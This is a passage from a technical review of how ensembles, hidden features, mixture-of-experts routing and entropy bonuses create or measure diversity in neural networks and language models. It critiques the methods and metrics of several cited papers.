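Both 2023 studies used image classifiers and tabular models that are tiny by current standards. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures how disagreement changes with size in several families of language models. It splits a model's avoidable error into diversity, which is the part that averaging with other models removes, and the error that the models share. Both parts shrink as models grow, but diversity shrinks more slowly. In the Qwen family, the fitted curves imply that a model ten times larger has about 24% less diversity and about 47% less shared error.

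This confirms that stronger models disagree less. But at larger sizes, averaging removes a larger share of the avoidable error, so an ensemble competes better with a single model that has the same total number of parameters. This supports using ensembles, but not training their members to disagree.

Independent training doesn't guarantee much diversity. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that separately trained networks for processing graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds, learned nearly the same function. The modest gains from combining them came almost entirely from averaging out random variation. Language models can share part of their training to save computation, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the longer they do so before splitting into separate copies, the less they disagree. Ensembles of lightly adapted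 copies of one finished model should therefore be among the least diverse.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tries negative correlation learning on language models, with two precautions. It trains the members one after another, because joint training can collapse to poor solutions. It also applies the diversity term only to each model's most likely next token. A language model gives probabilities to many thousands of tokens, so without this restriction it could score as diverse in a pathological way, for example by rearranging the tiny probabilities of tokens it would almost never choose. The paper still treats a general reward for diversity as an open problem.

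### Where a diversity term can help

The best evidence for a diversity term comes from an ensemble of small networks. Abdullayev, Devanne and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Time Series Classification with Diversity-Driven Neural Network Ensembles*, tested one on 128 datasets of measurements over time, such as sensor readings. Each network had about 2% of the parameters of a common alternative. They trained the networks in sequence and penalised each new one for features that resembled those of its predecessors. An ensemble of four did significantly better than four independent networks and about as well as five independent ones. The benefit was marginal with two members, and a fifth seemed to add little new.

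The gain is useful but modest, equivalent to saving one small network in five. The penalty compared the members' features because comparing their mistakes would not have worked. On most of the datasets, a single network already classified every training example correctly, so the members made almost no training errors that a penalty could push apart.

A diversity term should help when training data is scarce, for a similar reason that it helps small networks. With few examples, a model is more likely to be wrong on new inputs, and its mistakes depend more on chance. This is an inference from Abe and colleagues' explanation, and none of these experiments varied the amount of data. Giving each member less data to create diversity, however, can lower accuracy. When Lee and colleagues trained each member on a random sample of the training set, with some examples repeated and about 37% left out,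 the ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 80.7% to 78.4%, mainly because each network had fewer distinct examples to learn from.

A diversity term can also make sense when the members' answers are combined by something other than averaging. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues let each training image update only the member that did best on it. The ten classes ended up divided among the four members. The share of images on which at least one member was right rose from 89.8% to 93.1%, but the accuracy of the averaged prediction fell from 80.7% to 28.4%. Such an ensemble is useful only if a person or another system can pick out the right answer. The share with at least one right answer is also easy to inflate, since four members that each always named a different class would score 40% without having learned anything.

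Rewarding disagreement on every input doesn't seem to improve accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Abe and colleagues found that it still harmed large networks on a test set that differed somewhat from the training data. Rewarding disagreement only on inputs unlike the familiar data is more promising, since it leaves confident, correct predictions alone. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles* (2026) applies this approach to several small classifiers that share one frozen network and become nearly identical when trained on the task loss alone. It adds a term that encourages them to behave differently outside the familiar range, so that their disagreement can flag unusual satellite images.

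D-BAT, an earlier method of this kind, needs extra data on which the members are supposed to disagree, whereas an ordinary diversity term includes no information about where disagreement is wanted. According to Abe and colleagues' survey, D-BAT raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point on five of six datasets and by up to 10 points on the sixth.

A penalty meant to make the models in an ensemble differ has to act on something that affects their predictions. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) compares two penalties on a set of 32 small classifiers that share one network and recognise handwritten digits. The first forced the classifiers' weights to be orthogonal, and left a measure of how differently they behaved unchanged at 0.015. The second, which penalised correlated activations, raised that measure to 0.52 and made the classifiers better at detecting unfamiliar inputs close to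 the training data, with no loss of accuracy.

A designer can also make an ensemble more diverse without changing the training objective. *LoMETab* (2026), a method for tabular data, does this through how the members share weights and how much they differ randomly at the start. Its members stayed more diverse throughout training than those of a simpler design. Because the objective does not reward disagreement directly, training is not driven to inflate it, but the designer still has to check whether the extra disagreement improves the predictions.

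## Differences between hidden features and between experts

Designers can compare the members of an ensemble directly by their predictions. The features and experts inside a single network make no predictions of their own, so designers compare the network's intermediate values or count how often it uses each part. Parts can look very different by these measures and still contribute the same thing to the answer.

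### Decorrelating features

For each input, a layer of a network produces a list of numbers called activations, which show how strongly each feature is present. If two features always rise and fall together, one is redundant. A decorrelation loss penalises this redundancy.

Several such losses follow Barlow Twins, a method from 2021 for learning image features without labels. It makes two distorted versions of each image, for example by cropping it in different ways, and runs both through the network. It then computes C_km, the correlation across a batch of images between feature k in one version and feature m in the other, and lowers

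loss = Σ (1 − C_kk)² + w × Σ C_km²

The first sum is zero if every feature responds the same way to both versions of an image. A network could achieve that by learning one feature and repeating it a hundred times. The second sum, which covers all pairs of different features and is weighted by w, prevents this.

Barlow Twins makes the features within one network differ from each other. Its effect on differences between two networks is less obvious, because the first sum in its loss rewards each feature for matching its counterpart in the other network.

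### Parallel streams in a small language model

Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025), in *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, tried to make a model more reliable by giving it varied internal features. A hallucination is a statement that the model makes up or that its source text doesn't support. They froze the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters, and ran every input through it in several parallel streams, each with its own adapters (small sets of extra trainable weights). A small network weights the streams' final activations and combines them into one prediction. They trained on 20 million tokens of text with an added Barlow Twins loss between the streams.

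The reasoning comes from finance, where investors spread money over assets that don't fall together. Suppose P streams have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has

variance = σ² × ((1 − ρ)/P + ρ)

With four streams and a correlation of 0.1, the variance falls to 0.325σ². With a correlation of 0.9 it is still 0.925σ², and even an unlimited number of streams could not bring it below 0.9σ². (The ambiguity decomposition for ensembles expresses the same benefit through the spread of the predictions.)

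A smaller variance makes large errors rarer. According to the paper, the chance of an error larger than a tolerance δ is at most variance/(variance + δ²). If σ is 1 and δ is 2, this limit is 20% for one stream, 19% for four streams with a correlation of 0.9, and 7.5% for four with a correlation of 0.1. The proof wrongly assumes that the size of the error averages zero, which is possible only if there is never any error. A slightly weaker limit, variance/δ², doesn't need that assumption.

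Adding streams may not help if the streams also become more alike. Suppose the correlation between streams is 0.05 with two streams and grows by 0.05 with each one added. The variance of their average is then 0.53σ² with two streams, 0.36σ² with four and 0.43σ² with eight. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar prove that a best number of streams exists whenever the correlation keeps growing in a pattern of this kind.

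Nobody can measure the correlation of the errors directly, because that would require knowing the ideal activations. The paper uses an index of the activations themselves:

D = √(average of cos² over pairs of streams)

The cosines compare two streams' activations for the same input, after rescaling every feature to a mean of zero and a variance of one. D is 1 when the streams are copies of one another and 0 when they are all at right angles to one another, so a lower D means more diversity.

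### What the streams achieved

The best number of streams depended on the test. The changes below are relative to a single-stream model with about as many trainable weights.

| Test | Best number of streams | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, dialogue | 4 | +12.8% |
| HaluEval, question answering | 4 | +23.4% |
| HaluEval, summaries | 4 | +25.6% |
| MemoTrap | 8 | +8.8% |
| TruthfulQA, one true answer | 2 | +7.3% |
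| TruthfulQA, several true answers | 2 | +9.5% |
| Natural Questions | 1 | none |
| TriviaQA | 1 | none |
| PopQA | 1 | none |
| NQ-swap | 8 | +0.8% |

The first six tests measure hallucination, and their average gain is 14.6%. The other four measure recall of facts, and a single stream was best on three of them. That makes sense because averaging can reduce errors that differ between streams but cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

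Chakrabarti and Balachundhar describe these gains as reductions in hallucination of up to 25.6%, but the percentages are relative increases in test scores. On summaries, the score rose from 0.400 to 0.502. If the score is the share of correct answers, errors fell from 60% to about 50%, a reduction of 17%. HaluEval tests whether a model can detect made-up content, and if half the examples contain some, guessing would score 0.50. The best scores on its three parts were 0.516, 0.451 and 0.502. The streams may therefore have reduced the model's systematic errors without making it good at detecting hallucinations.

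The average also depends on choosing the best number of streams for each test after seeing the results. With four streams throughout, the gain on the hallucination tests is 12.8%, but the score on TriviaQA falls from 0.191 to 0.172. A developer who wants both benefits would have to change the number of streams from prompt to prompt. The paper's simple rule for doing this, based on a prompt's length and its share of questions, reached 99% of the best possible hallucination score.

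### Whether the index explains the gain

If lower D caused the improvement, the version with the lowest D should have done best. It didn't:

| Version, with four streams | D | Average change on hallucination tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared adapters | 0.999 | +0.5% |
| Shared adapters, Barlow Twins | 0.999 | +1.4% |
| Separate adapters | 0.354 | +2.9% |
| Separate adapters, Barlow Twins | 0.153 | +4.9% |
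| Separate adapters in attention only, Barlow Twins | 0.411 | +12.8% |

Attention is the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. Restricting the adapters to attention more than doubled the gain, even though the streams became more alike. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar conclude that where the streams differ matters more than how much they differ overall. If they are right, D is a poor guide to choosing among designs.

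The training loss doesn't match the index either. It is lowest when every feature correlates perfectly with its counterpart in the other stream and with nothing else. Two identical streams whose features are uncorrelated with one another meet that condition, but their D is 1, the worst possible value. This may be why adding the loss to shared adapters left D at 0.999. With separate adapters, D fell from 0.354 to 0.153, but this drop doesn't follow from the formula.

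In another experiment, the researchers copied activations from one stream into another at random positions in a trained model. D rose by about 0.03 and scores fell by 0.003 to 0.007. They take this as evidence that diversity causes the gains. But the copying also puts activations where the rest of the stream wasn't trained to handle them, and that damage could explain the small drop.

### A rotated copy

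A deeper problem is that D can be 0, the value for maximum diversity, even when two streams always make the same predictions. In an artificial example, one stream represents each input by two activations, (x, y), and a second stream represents it by (−y, x), which is the first rotated by 90 degrees. Their dot product is −xy + yx = 0 for every input, so D is 0. If the next layer of the second stream reverses the rotation, the two streams always make the same predictions, so their error correlation is 1 and averaging them does not improve accuracy.

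The proof that links D to the correlation excludes this case by assuming feature alignment. This means that, in the directions that matter to the output layer, no feature is positive in one stream and negative in the other for the same input. The example violates this assumption because the products of matching features are −xy and xy, so one of them is negative unless x or y is zero. The proof also assumes that both streams share their later layers, so the second stream has no layer of its own to undo the turn.

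If features are aligned across streams and none of the products of their activations is negative, a cosine of zero means that no feature is active in both streams at once, because the products can add up to zero only if each one is zero. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar argue that alignment comes naturally because the streams share a frozen model. Their evidence is that D is close to 1 in the version with shared adapters. But the streams in that version had collapsed into near copies, so this result is little evidence that features stay aligned in streams that have learned to differ.

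Even with alignment, the guarantee ρ ≤ C × D is weak. C is at least the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest factors by which the output layer stretches any direction. If that ratio is 10, C is at least 100, and the formula limits ρ only when D is below 0.01. For the formula to limit ρ in the best version, where D is 0.411, the ratio would have to be below about 1.6. The paper fits C and a noise level to the test results instead of calculating C from the network. The fitted curve accounts for 94% of the variation in reliability, which supports the shape of the curve but not the assumptions behind it.

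An exact rotated copy is unlikely in this model because the adapters are too small to rotate all 896 of its activations and then rotate them back. Networks with entirely separate weights don't have this limit.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, avoids the problem by comparing how two networks relate the inputs to one another. For each network, it builds a table of the dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs, after subtracting the average activation. If K is the table for one network and L the table for the other, then

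linear CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

CKA is the cosine between the two networks' tables of dot products. It is 1 when the similarities between inputs in one network are proportional to those in the other. Rotating all of a network's activations leaves every dot product unchanged, so a rotated copy has a CKA of 1 with the original. So does a copy with its features reordered or every activation doubled.

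These properties showed that an attempt at diversity in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* had failed. The method trained networks one after another and prevented each from using the weight directions that had mattered most in earlier networks. It did succeed on a dataset by Shah and colleagues in which every picture combines a digit with a photograph and either one is enough to predict the label. The early networks used only the digit, but the later ones misclassified more than 60% of pictures when the photograph was swapped.

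On a larger image task, the benefit almost disappeared. The researcher used the ensemble's features to recognise photographs from another collection, and accuracy was 30.4% with the method and 29.8% with an ordinary ensemble. The CKA between members was also about the same in both ensembles, so the networks had probably relearned the same features in a different order, even though their weights met the orthogonality rule.

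Each new network was then trained to have a low CKA with an earlier one, which raised accuracy on the image task to 35.7%. With small language models trained on simple stories, the same method did not improve predictions on unfamiliar text. The loss was 7.69, compared with 7.68 for ordinary ensembles, and four variants of the method were no better. The activations had become less similar, but the gradients of the task loss had not, which suggests that the models still behaved in much the same way.

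There is at least one easy way to lower CKA without changing a network's predictions. Suppose a network has 100 independent features of equal strength, and a second network has the same features but greatly amplifies one of them. The amplified feature then dominates the second network's table, and the CKA falls towards 0.1. The next layer can shrink that feature again, so the two networks may still make identical predictions. Nobody has shown that the language models did exactly this, but training a network to lower its CKA rewards changes like this.

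### Orthogonal weights

Another approach is to make the weights themselves different. This difference is easy to compute and requires no data. But in the digit experiment in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, making the weights orthogonal did not increase the diversity of the 32 classifiers, measured as one minus the average CKA between their activations.

The reason is that each classifier had two layers and the penalty applied only to the first, so the second layer could undo whatever the first did, as in the example of the rotated copy. When each classifier had a single layer, orthogonal weights sometimes helped detect unfamiliar images. The detection score is the chance that the classifiers disagree more about an unfamiliar image than about a familiar one. With features from a strong image network, this score rose from 0.812 to 0.843 for unfamiliar images close to the familiar ones and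 from 0.858 to 0.892 for more distant ones. With a weaker image network, a measure of diversity in the weights rose from 0.04 to 0.98, but the detection score rose by only 0.01 on close images and fell by 0.01 on distant ones.

The penalty that worked better is also modelled on Barlow Twins. It puts the activations of all 32 classifiers into one long list and penalises correlation between any two entries, including the same feature in two classifiers. Identical classifiers therefore score badly, unlike identical streams under the loss between parallel streams, which could score perfectly.

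Even this penalty can worsen detection if it is too strong. With the strong image network, detection was best at a weight of about 0.5. At a weight of 4, the score had fallen from 0.858 to 0.765 on close images and from 0.912 to 0.833 on distant ones, while measured diversity kept rising. With the weaker network, the penalty made the classifiers' predictions vary much more but lowered detection from 0.644 to 0.591 on close images, because the extra disagreement didn't separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

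### Keeping every expert in use

A different concern with mixtures of experts is that some experts may not be used at all. The router scores every expert for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, so a model can have many weights but use only some of them for each token. But an expert that happens to get more tokens early in training learns more, so the router tends to send it even more tokens.

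This is called routing collapse. Without any balancing, a router may at first send every token in a layer to a single expert and still rely on just two after billions of tokens, while the others take up memory and contribute nothing. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss:

balance loss = α × N × Σ f_i P_i

In the loss αN Σ f_i P_i, N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, P_i is the average probability that the router gives it, and α is the weight. With four experts and one expert per token, the loss is α if the router uses all four equally, 2α if it splits tokens and probability evenly between two, and 4α if it always picks the same one with probability 1. Because f_i comes from counting, it has no useful gradient. Training therefore acts on P_i and lowers the probability most for the busiest experts.

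The loss can even fall below its value for perfect balance. Suppose a router sends 60% of tokens to the first of two experts, with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the other 40% to the second, with probabilities of 0 and 1. The average probabilities are 0.306 and 0.694, and the loss is 2α × (0.6 × 0.306 + 0.4 × 0.694) = 0.92α. This is only slightly below the α that equal use would give, but it shows that the loss is only a proxy even for balance.

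Balancing is still better than allowing collapse. Language models trained with the loss can predict both training text and new text better than otherwise identical models trained without it. But when Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared weights for this loss from 0 to 0.01 in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, small weights left the load uneven, while large ones noticeably worsened the model's predictions.

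### Equal use and specialisation

A balanced model can have experts that all do the same thing. Suppose four experts have identical weights and the router sends each token to one of them at random. Every f_i and P_i is a quarter, so the loss is α, the same as for four perfectly balanced specialists. Yet the layer can do no more than a single expert, so three quarters of its expert weights are redundant.

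The loss can also be lower for identical experts than for useful specialists. If 70% of the training text is in English and 10% is in each of three other languages, a router that gives each language its own expert has a loss of 4α × (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²) = 2.08α. Four identical experts with equal loads have a loss of α. Some researchers suspect this is partly why there is so little strong evidence that experts specialise by subject.

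The loss depends heavily on the set of tokens over which it is calculated. Suppose a batch contains four texts of equal length: a computer program, a French novel, a proof and a news report. Each text goes entirely to its own expert. Over the whole batch, every expert handles a quarter of the tokens and the loss is α. If the loss is calculated separately for each text, it is 4α, because each text uses only one expert. Balancing within every text would force the expert for programs to process French novels too. If the experts were identical and tokens were assigned to them at random, the loss would be about α either way.

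A larger batch gives experts more room to specialise, if it contains a mixture of subjects. But work that is balanced over a large batch can still be uneven at a given moment. Developers often place experts on different chips, and if all the tokens in a small batch go to one expert, the other chips sit idle.

### Balancing without a loss

Wang and colleagues remove the balancing loss and adjust the router directly. Each expert has a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when it chooses where to send a token. After each batch, the method lowers the bias of every expert that got more tokens than average and raises the bias of those that got fewer, by a small fixed amount. For example, the router would choose an expert with a score of 0.55 and a bias of +0.02 (0.57 in total) over one with a score of 0.60 and a bias of −0.04 (0.56 in total). The biases affect only this choice,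 and the weight that the model gives to an expert's output still depends on the original score.

Balancing then works as a constraint and adds no gradient of its own to the rest of the model. The method also sums the load over a whole batch, so it doesn't force each text to use all the experts. Wang and colleagues compared this method with a balancing loss in models of two sizes.

| Total parameters | Method | Perplexity | Excess load of the busiest expert |
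|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Balancing loss | 9.56 | 72% |
| 1 billion | Biases | 9.50 | 4% |
| 3 billion | Balancing loss | 7.97 | 52% |
| 3 billion | Biases | 7.92 | 4% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The last column shows how far the busiest expert's load exceeds an equal share, measured over a whole set of test texts. The biases greatly improved balance but lowered perplexity by only about 0.6%. With a step of 0.0001, the load was uneven early in training, and with 0.01, the biases fluctuated too much later on, so the researchers chose 0.001.

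An older alternative lets each expert choose a fixed number of tokens, which makes the load equal. But whether an expert takes a token can then depend on later tokens in the text, which a language model is supposed to predict. Wang and colleagues calculate that nine such layers with 16 experts each, and an average of two experts per token, could pass on about 50 bits per token, more than enough to identify the next token. The training loss could then be low because the model had learned to use information from later tokens, which is not available when it generates new text.

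Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) later used the bias method in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*, a study of how to carry training settings from small models to large ones. They report that loads stayed even as the number of experts grew. They change each bias in proportion to the imbalance instead of by a fixed step. Wang and colleagues had tried a similar rule and found that it improved balance slightly but did not improve predictions.

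The bias method doesn't always do better than the standard balancing loss. In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) trained models with 10.3 billion parameters and averaged their scores on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. The average was 66.3% with the standard loss and 64.3% with the biases. The step size for the biases was 0.01, which Wang and colleagues had found too large. But in a smaller model the biases also did worse with a step of 0.001, scoring 50.8% against 54.0% for the standard loss. Test scores need not follow perplexity, so the two papers don't strictly contradict each other, but they show that the advantage of the biases depends on the training set-up.

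### Testing what the experts can do

Teng and colleagues argue that balancing controls how many tokens an expert gets but not whether it handles them well. Routers make mistakes, and a model performs worse if the experts that the router rarely ranks first are poorly trained. Their method keeps the balancing loss and adds a term for competence. It tracks the task loss on each expert's tokens, weighting each token by how much the expert contributed to the output. It then gives extra weight in training to the experts with the highest losses.

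In the larger model, this raised the average test score from 66.3% to 67.7%. The experts' losses became more equal while their average hardly changed. When the researchers sent tokens to experts that the router had ranked in the middle, the resulting rise in loss was 4.3% smaller than under standard training.

The misrouting result is ambiguous on its own. The experts could have become more robust to misrouting simply by becoming more alike, since a model with identical experts would lose nothing from it. Teng and colleagues also measured the mutual information between experts and subjects, which is how much one can learn about a text's subject from knowing the expert. It rose, which is evidence against the experts having become more alike.

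Mutual information can also fail to show that experts are identical. With four equally common subjects and four experts, it is 0 bits if the router chooses at random and 2 bits if the router sends each subject to its own expert, even if all four experts are the same. Swapping the experts after training would reveal this, since the loss on each subject should rise if its expert has learned something that the others have not.

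## Randomness in a model's choices

An agent's policy assigns probabilities to its possible actions, and a language model does the same for its possible next tokens. The entropy of these probabilities measures how varied the choices are, without an embedding or a second network for comparison. The simplest way to train for variety is to add that entropy to the reward. This entropy bonus was designed for agents long before language models existed, and it has worked better for some of those agents than for language models.

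### The entropy bonus

An agent with an entropy bonus maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ × (reward at step t + λ × entropy of the policy at step t)

where γ is the discount factor and λ is again the weight on diversity. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, traces the idea to work by Williams and Peng in 1991. In its fullest form, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent also takes account of how random it will be able to be in later situations when it decides what to do now.

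Designers use the bonus to prevent entropy collapse, in which an agent settles on a mediocre action before it has found a better one. An agent that drops the alternatives completely loses the bonus.

The bonus also changes which policy is best. Under the full objective, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the expected future reward after that action, including future bonuses. Suppose an agent makes a single choice among four actions, where one earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. With λ = 0.1, the best policy picks the rewarded action 99.99% of the time. With λ = 1, it does so only 48% of the time. In a small action space, a designer can therefore find a weight that encourages exploration early on and barely reduces reward at the end.

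### Robots that need precision

In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) compared two popular training methods on six control tasks. Soft actor-critic (SAC) uses the maximum-entropy objective, and they chose proximal policy optimization (PPO) to represent methods that don't. SAC did better with a hopping robot, a two-link arm that has to balance, and an agent that has to get round a wall to reach its goal. It did worse at steering a vehicle at high speed, flying a four-rotor drone and controlling a four-legged robot. SAC learned quickly with a simplified model of the drone but always failed with a realistic one, on which PPO could succeed.

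An artificial example in the same paper explains how this can happen. The agent picks a number between −1 and 1. Negative numbers lead to a good state and the rest to a bad one. In the good state it picks again, and earns 1 if the number is between −0.1 and 0.1 but −20 otherwise. In the bad state it gets −1 whatever it picks. The weight λ is 1. For an agent that chooses evenly within a range, the entropy is the logarithm of the range's width, which can be negative. Leaving out the small effect of the discount factor, the two states are worth:

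| State | Range the agent can safely use | Reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.2 wide | 1 | −1.61 | −0.61 |
| Bad | 2 wide | −1 | 0.69 | −0.31 |

The bad state has the higher total because the agent can act completely at random there without losing anything more. SAC learned to go to the bad state, and PPO learned to go to the good one.

More training would not help SAC here, because the bad state is better under the combined objective. Zhang and colleagues prove that one can add states like these to any task with continuous actions so that the highest-reward policy stays the same but the combined objective favours the lowest-reward policy. Because this is a worst case, they also tested whether the effect matters in practice by changing SAC to ignore entropy wherever it greatly altered the values of the actions. The change improved SAC's control of both the vehicle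 and the drone. This result is better evidence than the comparison with PPO, because SAC and PPO differ in many other ways.

### Collapse in language models

Language models lose entropy quickly when developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, saw this in 11 models from four families. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had already made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The relationship Cui and colleagues fitted to such runs is

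performance = −a × exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants. Here exp(H) is the effective number of next tokens. It can't fall below 1, so performance can't rise above b − a, and a model that has used up its entropy has little left to gain. At low entropies the curve is almost straight, so it makes sense that losing about three quarters of the entropy went with about three quarters of the gain.

The formula describes runs in which nobody intervened, so it doesn't show that every gain requires a loss of entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a bonus that switches on only when entropy falls below its level before training. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, kept rising and overtook that of a run without the bonus. They also found that entropy collapse is associated with overconfidence. Ordinary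 training raised the probabilities of both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between them. A small entropy bonus reduced this effect, which would help a designer who wants to use a model's uncertainty as a warning.

*STARE* (2026) attributes the collapse to GRPO giving every token in an answer the same credit. The model samples likely tokens most often, so a successful answer consists mostly of tokens that were already likely, and training makes them even more likely. Jin and colleagues also identify the tokens in above-average answers as the main cause.

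### Synonyms, strategies and solutions

The entropy bonus measures only the randomness of the next action, but researchers also take entropy as a sign of variety among whole strategies and of exploration that finds reward.

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra half the time and by geometry half the time, and always writes each solution in the same words. The entropy of its answers is ln 2, or 0.69. Another model always uses algebra, but at 1,000 places in the answer it picks one of two synonyms at random. The entropies of these choices add, so its answers have an entropy of 1,000 × ln 2, or 693. A plain entropy bonus therefore rewards the second model 1,000 times as much as the first. If the second model also used geometry half the time, its entropy would rise by just 0.1%. Dividing entropy by answer length doesn't change the ranking if both models write equally long answers.

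A model may use varied strategies and still earn no reward, either. If algebra and geometry both fail on this problem, the first model's entropy of 0.69 doesn't help it. Suppose the model then starts using a third method that does work, and uses it in 1% of its answers. Its entropy rises only to 0.74, but 64 attempts would now include a correct answer 47% of the time.

These quantities can also move in different directions in real training runs. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tracked planning phrases such as "let's try a different approach" in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*. The entropy of the next token often fell during training while the entropy of the distribution of planning phrases rose, so they argue that falling token entropy doesn't mean exploration has stopped. But their measure has a similar weakness, because a model that used the same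 20 planning phrases equally often in every answer would score ln 20, or about 3.0, even if all its answers took the same route.

*BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared continuations of the same unfinished solution, which is closer to what internal diversity usually means. Each model continued each of 200 partial solutions to competition problems 128 times, and another language model grouped the continuations by meaning. After reinforcement learning, the average number of distinct continuations fell by about 2 for Qwen3-8B and about 8 for Gemma 3 12B, so the training had narrowed the models' reasoning and not only their wording.

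The narrower models were still better in some ways at getting the right answer. In a test with mazes, reinforcement learning raised the share that Qwen3-8B solved from 7.6% to 13.0%, and the probability that it turned back at a dead end from 0.7% to 15%. But when Saha and colleagues blocked every move into a wall, the more varied model, without reinforcement learning, solved 62.6% of the mazes and the narrower one solved 39.2%. Reinforcement learning seems to have helped largely by teaching the model to avoid walls.

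Higher uncertainty within a single attempt can be a bad sign. *ExTra* (2026) examined 600 unfinished solutions to hard problems and found that those with lower average token entropy were somewhat more likely to lead to a correct answer. The correlation between entropy and success was −0.23.

Jin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics alone and calculated how its entropy and its test scores moved together during training. They used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1:

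| Test | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

Pass@64 is the share of problems for which at least one of 64 answers is correct. It correlated positively with entropy on all five maths tests, while average accuracy was mostly only weakly related to entropy. One would expect this if randomness helps a model find an occasional right answer without improving its typical one. The strong negative correlation for programming is hard to interpret, because entropy falls during training anyway and the programming scores may have improved for other reasons.

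### A vocabulary of 152,000 tokens

Suppose the example with four actions instead used a language model's vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, with only one token earning the reward of 1 and λ still 0.1. The best policy now picks that token just 12.7% of the time, because there are so many wrong tokens that their tiny probabilities add up to the other 87.3%. If the answer has to contain two particular tokens in a row, the best policy gets it right about once in a million attempts.

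Shen derives a general limit on how much reward the bonus can cost. The part that comes from the bonus itself is

λ × (T × ln(number of actions) − ln(number of best answers))

where T is the number of steps. With one best answer, this is about 460λ for a game with 100 actions and 100 steps, and about 98,000λ for a language model that writes 8,192 tokens. The limit is a worst case, and it shrinks when a problem has many good answers. In a test with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal but not when 5 or fewer were.

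Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind DIVER, make a similar argument about training itself in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*. At a typical step, fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary have a probability above one in a million. The entropy gradient multiplies the change in each token's probability p by 1 + ln p. The size of this factor is 0.3 for a token with a probability of one half and 12.8 for one with a probability of one in a million. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this factor alone doesn't determine a token's effect on the gradient, since training also changes the probabilities of unlikely tokens very little at a time.

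Giving probability to unlikely tokens is nevertheless an effective way to raise entropy. Suppose a model is split evenly between two sensible next tokens. Moving 1% of the probability to a third sensible token raises the entropy by 0.05, while spreading the same 1% over the rest of the vocabulary raises it by 0.17. But the model then has a 1% chance of writing a stray token at every step, or about ten in an answer of 1,000 tokens, and it has to continue from each one.

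With a weight of 0.05, one run by Hu and colleagues drifted towards uniform output, in which every token is about equally likely. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a weight of just 0.005 made entropy explode within 40 steps and left the model's text mostly meaningless. A weight of 0.001 caused no explosion.

In Jiang and colleagues' formula, the bonus is averaged over the answer, so it can't exceed 0.005 × ln 152,064, or 0.06. A correct answer earns 1. Meaningless text therefore scores poorly even on the combined objective, unlike the bad state in the robot example. A plausible explanation for why training still produces it is that the method is a variant of GRPO, so when all the answers to a question are wrong, only the bonus is left to optimise. This happens more often as the text gets worse.

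Hu and colleagues tested whether unlikely tokens cause the harm. On AIME 2024, a model scored 57.9% with no bonus, 53.2% with a bonus over the whole vocabulary, and 58.1% with a bonus restricted to likely tokens. The restriction removed the harm, but the bonus still brought almost no benefit.

### Clamped, selective and reweighted entropy

Several methods from 2025 keep the idea of the bonus but narrow what it acts on:

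| Method | Tokens that count | Places in the answer | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bonus | All | All | Raises entropy, with a fixed weight |
| Clamped (Shen) | The likeliest | All | Raises entropy, with a weight that adapts |
| Selective (Jiang and colleagues) | The likeliest | The most uncertain | Holds entropy near its starting level |
| Reweighted (Jin and colleagues) | Those the model wrote | Above-average answers | Adjusts how strongly training reinforces them |

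Shen's method recomputes the entropy after removing the least likely tokens. It raises the weight of the entropy bonus when this entropy falls below a chosen range and lowers the weight when the entropy rises above it. In the test with 100,000 actions, the method helped even when few actions were optimal. It also beat the plain entropy bonus on maths benchmarks.

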